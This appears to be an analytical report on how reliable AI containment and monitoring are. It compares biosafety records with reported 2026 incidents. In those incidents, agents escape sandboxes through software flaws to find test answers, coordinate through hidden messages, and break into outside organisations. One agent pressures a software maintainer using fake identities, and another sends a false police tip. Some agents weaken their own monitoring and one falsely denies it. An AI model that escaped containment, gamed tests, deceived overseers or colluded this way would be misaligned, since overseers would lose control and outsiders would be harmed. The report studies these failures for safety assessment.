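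These testers would also have added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Using both would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, which is a credit of 1.05 for the human review. The testers worked separately from the classifier, so their low catch rate on these commands can't have come from relying on it. The commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

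Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, but knowing that somebody was evaluating them might have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence about routine approval by ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about trained security reviewers who have time to investigate.

Many users turn the check off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other 75% of sessions, they would catch about 10% overall. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

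Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

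### What reduces human error

Automated review has the best measurements so far, although its results vary with the test. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, which gives it a credit of about six. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

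Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which raises the credit from about 8 to 14 for attacks of that kind. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

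Auto mode also makes the agent go back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. This limits repeated attempts, but Anthropic has not published a separate measurement of its effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviewers would see far fewer requests than the testers did and might do better, though we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

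Better design can reduce errors without asking people to be more careful. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator picks the wrong control 3 times in 1,000 from a group of identical ones distinguished only by labels. Drawing lines on the panel to show how the controls relate cuts this sixfold, to 1 in 2,000. They also estimated that operators are about a hundred times as likely to turn a control the wrong way when its direction goes against what people expect, and that under high stress they turn such a control the wrong way half the time.

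Checklists help less than they seem to, because people misuse them. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator following a long written procedure skips a given valve 10 times in 1,000, or 3 times in 1,000 if they have to tick off each step. But they also estimated that half of operators do several steps and then tick them all at once, which loses the benefit. The average with a checklist is therefore 6.5 times in 1,000, an improvement of about 1.5-fold instead of threefold. Some experienced reviewers of their handbook thought misuse was even more common.

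Laboratories also have simple remedies, such as using blunt plastic needles to transfer liquids and carrying containers on carts. Eliminating needle sticks and similar injuries would have prevented at most about a quarter of the NIH incidents. The benefit of training is harder to estimate. Klotz notes that institutions reporting infections to NIH described training much like that in Fouchier's laboratory, so training did not prevent every infection, but we cannot tell from this how many it did prevent.

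Aviation has the most encouraging long-term record. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same kind of accident. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The FAA then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame. Ritterson and Casagrande report that the accident rate later fell to about a third of its level in the early 1970s. Aircraft and training also changed over those decades, so reporting can explain only part of the fall.

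## What does the record of AI containment failures show?

Most of the public evidence on AI containment failures comes from reports that developers and testers published between July and October 2026. Many of the failures happened during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well an AI agent can break into simulated computers. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model this way, because the filters would hide what the model can do. With the filters off, the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

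### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in sandboxes meant to keep agents off the internet, and had tested them beforehand. In July 2026, agents got past the barriers through previously unknown software flaws and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test questions.

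Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. On May 12, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another, although most were supposed to work alone. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff said the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, closed the route it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

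OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Another OpenAI alert, on July 19, led to a wider investigation, and staff connected the two events the next day. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the internal team first saw the disallowed internet access.

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the responders correctly identified its source. But nobody stopped the test in response, so the monitoring earned no credit for preventing the break-in. An assessor who asked only whether the tool had detected the activity would count this as a success. As with the laboratory airflow alarm, the credit for monitoring depends on what people do after an alert.

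### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24.

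An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In six runs, models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the failure had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

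In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, although the models in them also had internet access. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, about seven months old, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are too few to estimate how many others it might have missed.

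### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' filters switched off. Its sandbox was meant to protect AISI's own systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* found that no agent had tried to break out of it. To protect the rest of the internet, AISI relied on the expectation that agents would keep to their task.

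AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. AISI detected the activity in three days, much faster than Anthropic's three to seven months, but it had not designed any monitoring to do so. One agent's traffic happened to trigger a general security alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

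### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

The largest known gap in an AI safeguard was in ordinary company operations. Anthropic's screening programs, called classifiers, are meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic released the first models with this protection in May 2025, but the platforms where contractors test and rate its models had no such screening until April 2026.

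According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, about 50,000 people had access to the models and generated around 133 million exchanges with them. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with harmful intentions could probably have been hired.

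In a common-cause failure, a single setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. If the logs had kept running, reviewers might have noticed harmful requests that the classifiers should have stopped. With both off, nobody could find them without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

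That conclusion is plausible, partly because most of the conversations were short. But staff read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion relies heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous ones. The absence of known misuse also doesn't make the safeguard more reliable. By mid-July 2026, the classifiers had been in use for about 14 months but had been off for this traffic for 11 of them. Over that period, a harmful request on these platforms therefore had at least a 79% chance (11/14) of meeting no classifier. The classifiers earned a credit of at most about 1.3 there, however well they worked when they were on.

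The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published its February 2026 report. The report's "very low" rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon relied partly on the classifiers, but Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic corrected the rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

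The correction was justified even though nobody found any harm. A risk rating covers what could have happened, and for those nine months a determined person had a way around the safeguard. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. This is a reason to give its other safeguards less credit too, at least until somebody has checked that they are running everywhere they should be.

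The same platforms had another failure, which Anthropic learned about from an outsider in April 2026. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic had not noticed the problem itself, but contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

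### Late warnings to governments and police

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. This count doesn't show how often the agents misbehave, because it isn't divided by the very large number of agents OpenAI runs. A company that searches harder will also publish more cases than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave better.

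People outside the companies sometimes learned about the failures late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

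Anthropic disclosed more failures on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

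These delays reduce the credit late detection can earn for limiting harm. An organisation that hears about a break-in within days can change its passwords and check its data, but after three months any damage may already be done. After detecting its first three incidents, Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days, so almost all of the delay came from slow detection.

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an assessor can't treat an agent's behaviour and its monitoring as independent safeguards if the agent can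 weaken the monitoring.

The public record is also missing at least one case. The Next Web reports that Anthropic removed an entire incident from its August report before publishing it. A Claude model asked to review the draft had described that incident as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

### Base rates from 0.002% to 21%

Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in about 141,000 runs, or 0.002%. AISI found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, a rate almost 4,000 times as high. Other ways of counting the same events produce an even wider range. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says nine of the ten AISI runs with unauthorised action came from one model, Claude Mythos 5.

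| What is counted | Failures | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review, incidents | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 (0.002%) |
| Anthropic's first review, runs with a break-in | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 (0.004%) |
| Anthropic's wider search, incidents | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 (21%) |
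| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 (3%) |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 runs | none seen |

Anthropic's wider search found one more incident than its first review, but the calculated incident rate fell by a factor of about 2,500. Most of the extra transcripts came from work that was much less likely to lead to a break-in, so adding them lowered the rate without making any test safer.

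#### Internet access

Every agent in AISI's tests had internet access, so an agent could act against somebody outside without any barrier failing. The 8% is therefore closer to a measure of how often agents attempted something harmful than to a probability that containment fails. Anthropic's 0.002% combines how often the connection was open by mistake with how often a model then misused it.

The two results may be more consistent than they look. If models in Anthropic's tests misbehaved in 8% of the runs with an open connection, six bad runs would imply only about 73 such runs out of 141,006. If there were thousands, the models in Anthropic's tests behaved much better than those in AISI's. Anthropic has not published the number of runs with an open connection. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the company also did not fully explain which models,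 period and types of test the 141,006 runs cover.

#### Disabled safeguards and difficult tasks

Both organisations ran their tests without the filters that customers' models have, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. They also told the agents to attack computers, which most customers never ask agents to do.

Agents appear to misbehave more when they can't complete a task legitimately. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI has stronger evidence. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as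 one that some model had solved. A tester could raise or lower the failure rate considerably just by changing the mix of tasks.

#### What counted as an incident

AISI counted actions that went beyond the limits of the test, including unsuccessful ones, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. By Anthropic's stricter standard, AISI's total might have been much smaller, since the most serious attempts it recorded failed. Anthropic's figure of three also groups together four runs that attacked the same company, while AISI's figure of ten counts each run separately. If both figures counted runs, the gap between the two rates would be half as large.

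AISI's ten runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. The number of bad runs could easily have been much lower or higher, depending on whether that one agent had started.

#### How hard anyone looked

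AISI had only 122 runs to check, and combined an automated scan with manual review by experts. Anthropic used an automated search for its much larger set, which missed one incident in four. Before July 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and did so afterwards. A reported rate of zero could therefore mean only that a company never searched.

The rates also depend heavily on the model. AISI found no failures in 44 runs across five of the models, but a 21% failure rate for Mythos 5. A base rate from older models can therefore be far too low for a newer one, and averaging across models hides the difference. Newer models are not always worse. In simulations based on Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted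 unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### Were these only misconfigured tests?

Developers have replied that many of the failures are weak evidence about the products people use. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, because somebody had left a connection open and the models had been told that everything they saw was simulated. It also pointed out that the models ran without their usual safeguards, which would have blocked the behaviour.

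Later tests partly support this. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the auto mode classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

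These results are a good reason not to apply AISI's 8% to ordinary customers. But they come from testing safeguards on failures that had already happened, and OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review, so they probably overstate how well the same safeguards would detect new failures. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many failures when use is heavy. If it applied to AISI's 10 in 122, roughly 80 in every 100,000 runs would still involve unauthorised action.

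The reply is much weaker as a defence of containment. Anthropic itself wrote that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. The sandbox was the protection in these tests, so it failed if it had an open connection, whether the cause was a clever attack or a misunderstanding between two companies. The damaged drain at Pirbright was also an operational failure, and the virus still reached the farms. An assessor who removed configuration mistakes from the record would measure how well containment works when people make no mistakes.

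Misconfiguration does not explain every case. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, and neither the Philadelphia tip nor the gap in the biological classifiers involved a misconfigured sandbox.

Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its argument. After studying the incidents more closely, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited it as an encouraging sign that an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but in most replays that model continued.

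AISI (2026) replayed its own incident and reached a similar result. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. So an assessor should not give much credit to a model's stated values as a backup when a sandbox fails.

Anthropic's tests also showed that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had continued because it wrongly reasoned that it was in a simulation. It wrote this repeatedly, and the monitor accepted it. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

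### What the organisations changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape or for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

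Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every test. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and monitor it in real time. Checking the connection beforehand takes little effort and would very likely have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox. It found several more configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

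OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. It is also building its network controls so that no single compromised service can open a route to the internet. The new controls address the most serious weakness in the July setup, in which many agents shared a service with its own internet access.

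OpenAI also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have required the responders on June 27 to stop the test, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule helps only if somebody classifies the alert as severe, and in June the staff on call did not consider it serious enough to stop the run.

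AISI paused its riskiest tests and committed to tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI used to allow internet access by default in this kind of work, but now has to justify it for each test. It had accepted the risk of default access when models were less capable, and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

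## Does the biological record carry over to AI?

The biological record suggests an argument for distrusting AI containment:

1. Biologists have worked on containment for decades under regulation, yet published claims about its reliability proved too optimistic.
2. AI containment is younger and less regulated.
3. An assessor should therefore discount claims about AI containment more heavily.

A discount is the factor by which an assessor divides a claimed credit. If a developer claims that its safeguards cut a risk by a factor of 100 and the assessor applies a discount of 5, the safeguards earn a credit of 20.

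The argument has a gap, because a discount corrects for the difference between claimed and actual reliability, and a young field doesn't necessarily overstate its reliability. A developer that had poor safeguards and described them accurately would need no discount. The conclusion therefore depends on whether AI developers have weaker grounds for their claims than biologists had.

### How wrong were the biological claims?

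The official estimate for the Kansas livestock laboratory was perhaps 20 to 500 times too favourable, though the evidence for that range is thin. Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory was so extreme that no existing record can test it. Both were unusually bold forecasts made in support of work that somebody wanted to start or continue. The select-agent programme's more modest claim that regulated work has caused no reported illness among the public has held up so far. The record is therefore a better reason to distrust very small calculated risks than to distrust containment in general.

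The factors of 20 and 500 describe a whole chain of safeguards, so an assessor also can't divide the credit of every AI safeguard by them. Spread evenly over a chain of three safeguards, they become factors of about 2.7 and 8 for each one. Dividing each of the three credits by 500 would reduce the total credit by a factor of 125 million.

Some of the claims made for AI measures are too small to discount heavily. If Anthropic's grade of "weak" for monitoring means a credit of 2, dividing it by 20 gives 0.1, which would mean the monitor made harm ten times as likely.

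### What regulation changes

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI escapes as a series of virus leaks to show how the public would react if virologists behaved like AI companies. She points out that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. She also writes that they do not take catastrophic risks, which is harder to reconcile with the SARS infections in Beijing or the live anthrax from Dugway.

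Much of the guidance on AI containment is optional. For example, organisations can adapt the advice from Canada's AI safety institute on containing agents to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) looks for lessons for AI in the American select-agent programme, which regulates work with certain microbes. Before the programme began, the United States had no national rules on the use of these microbes. Laboratories now need a licence even to do research with them, whereas most licensing systems apply only when a product reaches the public. Officials suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 institutions were registered. Between 2014 and 2021, they refused 8 of 20 requests for experiments in a restricted category.

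These figures show that officials stopped some risky work, but not how many accidents this prevented. Licensing at the research stage would be relevant to AI because most of the 2026 escapes happened while companies were training or testing models.

However, regulation did not make biological forecasts accurate. A government department produced the Kansas estimate, and critics could expose its errors because Congress had ordered an outside review. If AI developers face fewer such checks, outsiders will find it harder to tell how large the discount should be.

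The select-agent programme is also weakest against the hazards that most resemble AI. It relies on a list of microbes already known to be dangerous, so it largely leaves out new ones that somebody might engineer. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that it would be decades before regulators could instead predict danger reliably enough from a microbe's genetic sequence.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect similar difficulty with AI, because new abilities often appear unexpectedly. Unlike a laboratory that stores anthrax, which knows what it has to contain, a developer has to contain a new model before learning everything the model can do. This is a better reason for a larger discount than the fact that the field is young.

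### Random failure and deliberate search

Biologists distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidents, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, and some forms of misuse as rarer but often more severe. Nearly all the failure rates in the biological record are accident rates, covering events such as torn gloves and leaking filters that the virus does nothing to cause.

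A capable AI model may try one route after another, learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. A four-digit suitcase lock shows how much this matters. A single random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, but someone who tries every combination will open it.

| Method | Chance of opening the lock within 40 tries | Chance on the next try after opening it once |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, with no memory of earlier ones | 0.4% | 0.01% |
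| Every combination in order, with memory | 0.4% | 100% |
| One digit at a time, with a click for each correct digit | 100% | 100% |

If someone tested the lock with random guesses, they would measure a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 and give it a credit of 10,000. That credit is right for accidents, but the same lock should get almost no credit against a person who can feel the clicks and has 40 tries.

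Ordinary AI runs resemble the random guesses because they show how often normal activity happens to hit a weak spot but include few attempts to find one. Anthropic's monitor, for example, caught nearly all of one set of hidden side tasks but missed the attacks that used a METR staff member's best strategy. Thousands more ordinary runs would have revealed that weakness only if some had happened to use the same strategy.

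Search also explains how a sandbox can hold for weeks and then fail. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) says OpenAI's agents first tried to reach the internet around April, weeks before they succeeded. The agents also divided up work through their shared messages, so one agent didn't need to repeat what others had done.

The risk from search doesn't depend on human-like intentions. If training rewards a system for high scores, and getting around a barrier raises the score, the system may learn to do so. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other issues, which is a fair criticism of the word but doesn't change this risk.

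Some safeguards also fail as soon as an agent interferes with them. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published a risk-management standard for AI agents that covers dangers such as agents undermining their own oversight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". A control that works only if the agent leaves it alone deserves no credit against an agent that can switch it off, though it may deserve some against accidents.

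Testing is also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In biology, Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that unannounced laboratory inspections find more high-risk violations than announced ones, partly because staff can clean up before an announced visit. If a model can tell tests from real work, every test is in effect an announced inspection. A model can also mistake real work for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 continued a real attack after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation.

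The biological accident record is a reasonable guide to AI failures that resemble accidents, such as a connection left open or a filter left off. It gives no failure rate for cases where an AI deliberately searches for a way past a safeguard. Credit for stopping such an AI has to come from tests in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguard.

### Changing models, many copies and shared flaws

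Old accident records remain useful in biology because the anthrax in a freezer changes little over decades, but AI models and their working conditions change within months. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal company service, a level of access Anthropic would have refused outright a year earlier. Anthropic believes that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the potential damage keeps growing. A failure rate from the previous year would describe a different model with less access.

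Developers also run many copies of a model at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists press reports of 700 to more than 1,000 agents working together.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when identical copies can share a flaw. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the average is one failure a year, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If instead one shared flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making all the copies fail together, the average is still one failure a year, but the chance of any failure that year is only 0.1%. The developer could then go decades without a failure and learn very little about the risk.

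Copies can also affect one another. Willison (2026) quotes Green, who observed that agents in separate sandboxes found a way to leave each other instructions, which changed what the recipients did. Green warns that personal AI assistants could similarly spread harmful instructions through email and shared documents. An assessor who counted each sandbox as an independent barrier would miss this influence between copies.

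Harm can also come through a route that the safeguards allow. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, notes that the agents in AISI's tests did not need to escape, because they could do more than their testers intended. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, similarly separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. The two fields are alike in this respect, since Dugway's live anthrax also left by an approved route.

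### What is easier with software

Several features of software justify a smaller discount. A developer can record everything an agent does and search the records later, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts, whereas most laboratory infections have no identified cause. AI researchers can also replay an incident many times to measure how often a safeguard holds, which nobody can do by repeatedly releasing a virus. And one update can fix every copy of a program, while each laboratory has to repair its own facilities.

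A developer can also stop an AI run. AISI halted all of its runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, and no health authority can do that with an outbreak. The United Nations University treats logging, interruption and rollback (undoing an agent's actions) as core to governing agents.

Software barriers can also be simple and exact. Before the summer's escapes, Brooker (2026) recommended a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can use. Because the layer follows fixed rules, an agent can't argue its way to an exception, as it might with a human reviewer. That is a good reason to give a well-built sandbox more credit than a model's statement that it will behave. But a sandbox is also software, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs through previously unknown flaws.

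Each of these advantages has a limit. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that an AI agent does not always produce the same output from the same input. One harmless replay therefore proves little, though evaluators can use many replays to measure how often the agent misbehaves. Even thousands of replays of a known attack leave unknown attacks untested. An update sent to every copy could spread a fault as well as a repair, and a single setting switched off both the filters and the logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Stopping a run helps only if somebody notices the problem and decides to stop it before the damage spreads outside.

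Developers should therefore earn credit for these advantages only where they use them, which OpenAI failed to do after its June alert.

The limited harm so far is good news about severity and makes a catastrophe from the models of mid-2026 look less likely. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a risk rating also has to allow for more capable models with more access, and Anthropic itself expects the possible damage to grow.

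### How far do experts trust control?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, is a leading advocate of AI control. *AI Control*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, presents his strategies for working safely with powerful AI systems even if they are not fully aligned, meaning their goals may differ from what their developers intended. They include constant auditing and "honeypotting", in which developers give a model tempting opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them.

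In principle, this approach could support a strong safety case for a model that nobody trusts, because the safeguards have to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. That is the right standard when a model could deliberately search for weaknesses. But the testers have to search at least as well as the model would. Otherwise, the model may find a weakness they missed, and the measured credit will be too high.

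The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are also fairly optimistic, though less so than before. In their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argued that people could keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call control an unsolved problem, but think it can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest enough. They would rather put extra money into control than into alignment.

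They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In a risk rating, a method that would have worked earns no credit if the company didn't use it.

Others treat control as a way to buy time. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that safeguards might be rapidly circumvented once AI can build ever smarter models. It also notes that sceptics see such warnings as marketing. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI's capabilities have already outpaced the ability to detect a loss of control. If that is right, credit for monitoring should expire, and developers should have to earn it again with each more capable model.

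Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most pessimistic position. In *The Problem*, they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at everything) with anything like current methods. This leaves almost no room to credit control and containment measures, because if sandboxes and monitors greatly reduced the risk, extinction would no longer be the expected outcome.

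They also argue that AI can pass through the human range quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If hacking or deception improved that fast, a safeguard that worked against one model might fail against the next. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how quickly the first escapes of 2026 led to attacks on other companies.

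Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They think the same events suggest that people will get warnings before a catastrophe, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But this evidence comes only from failures that people found, and any that agents hid successfully would be missing from the record.

Much of this dispute is about future systems, so an assessor who rates a current model for the next few months can give its safeguards some credit without settling the dispute. An assessor who gives the same credit to a much more capable model's safeguards without new tests is assuming that the optimists are right.

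## How much testing does a claimed reliability need?

If a developer says its monitor misses only 1 harmful action in 1,000, an assessor can ask how many tests support that figure. Even a perfect test record usually supports a much weaker claim than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each harmful attempt, and a tester stages *n* attempts. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can therefore reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the highest value that survives satisfies

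**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

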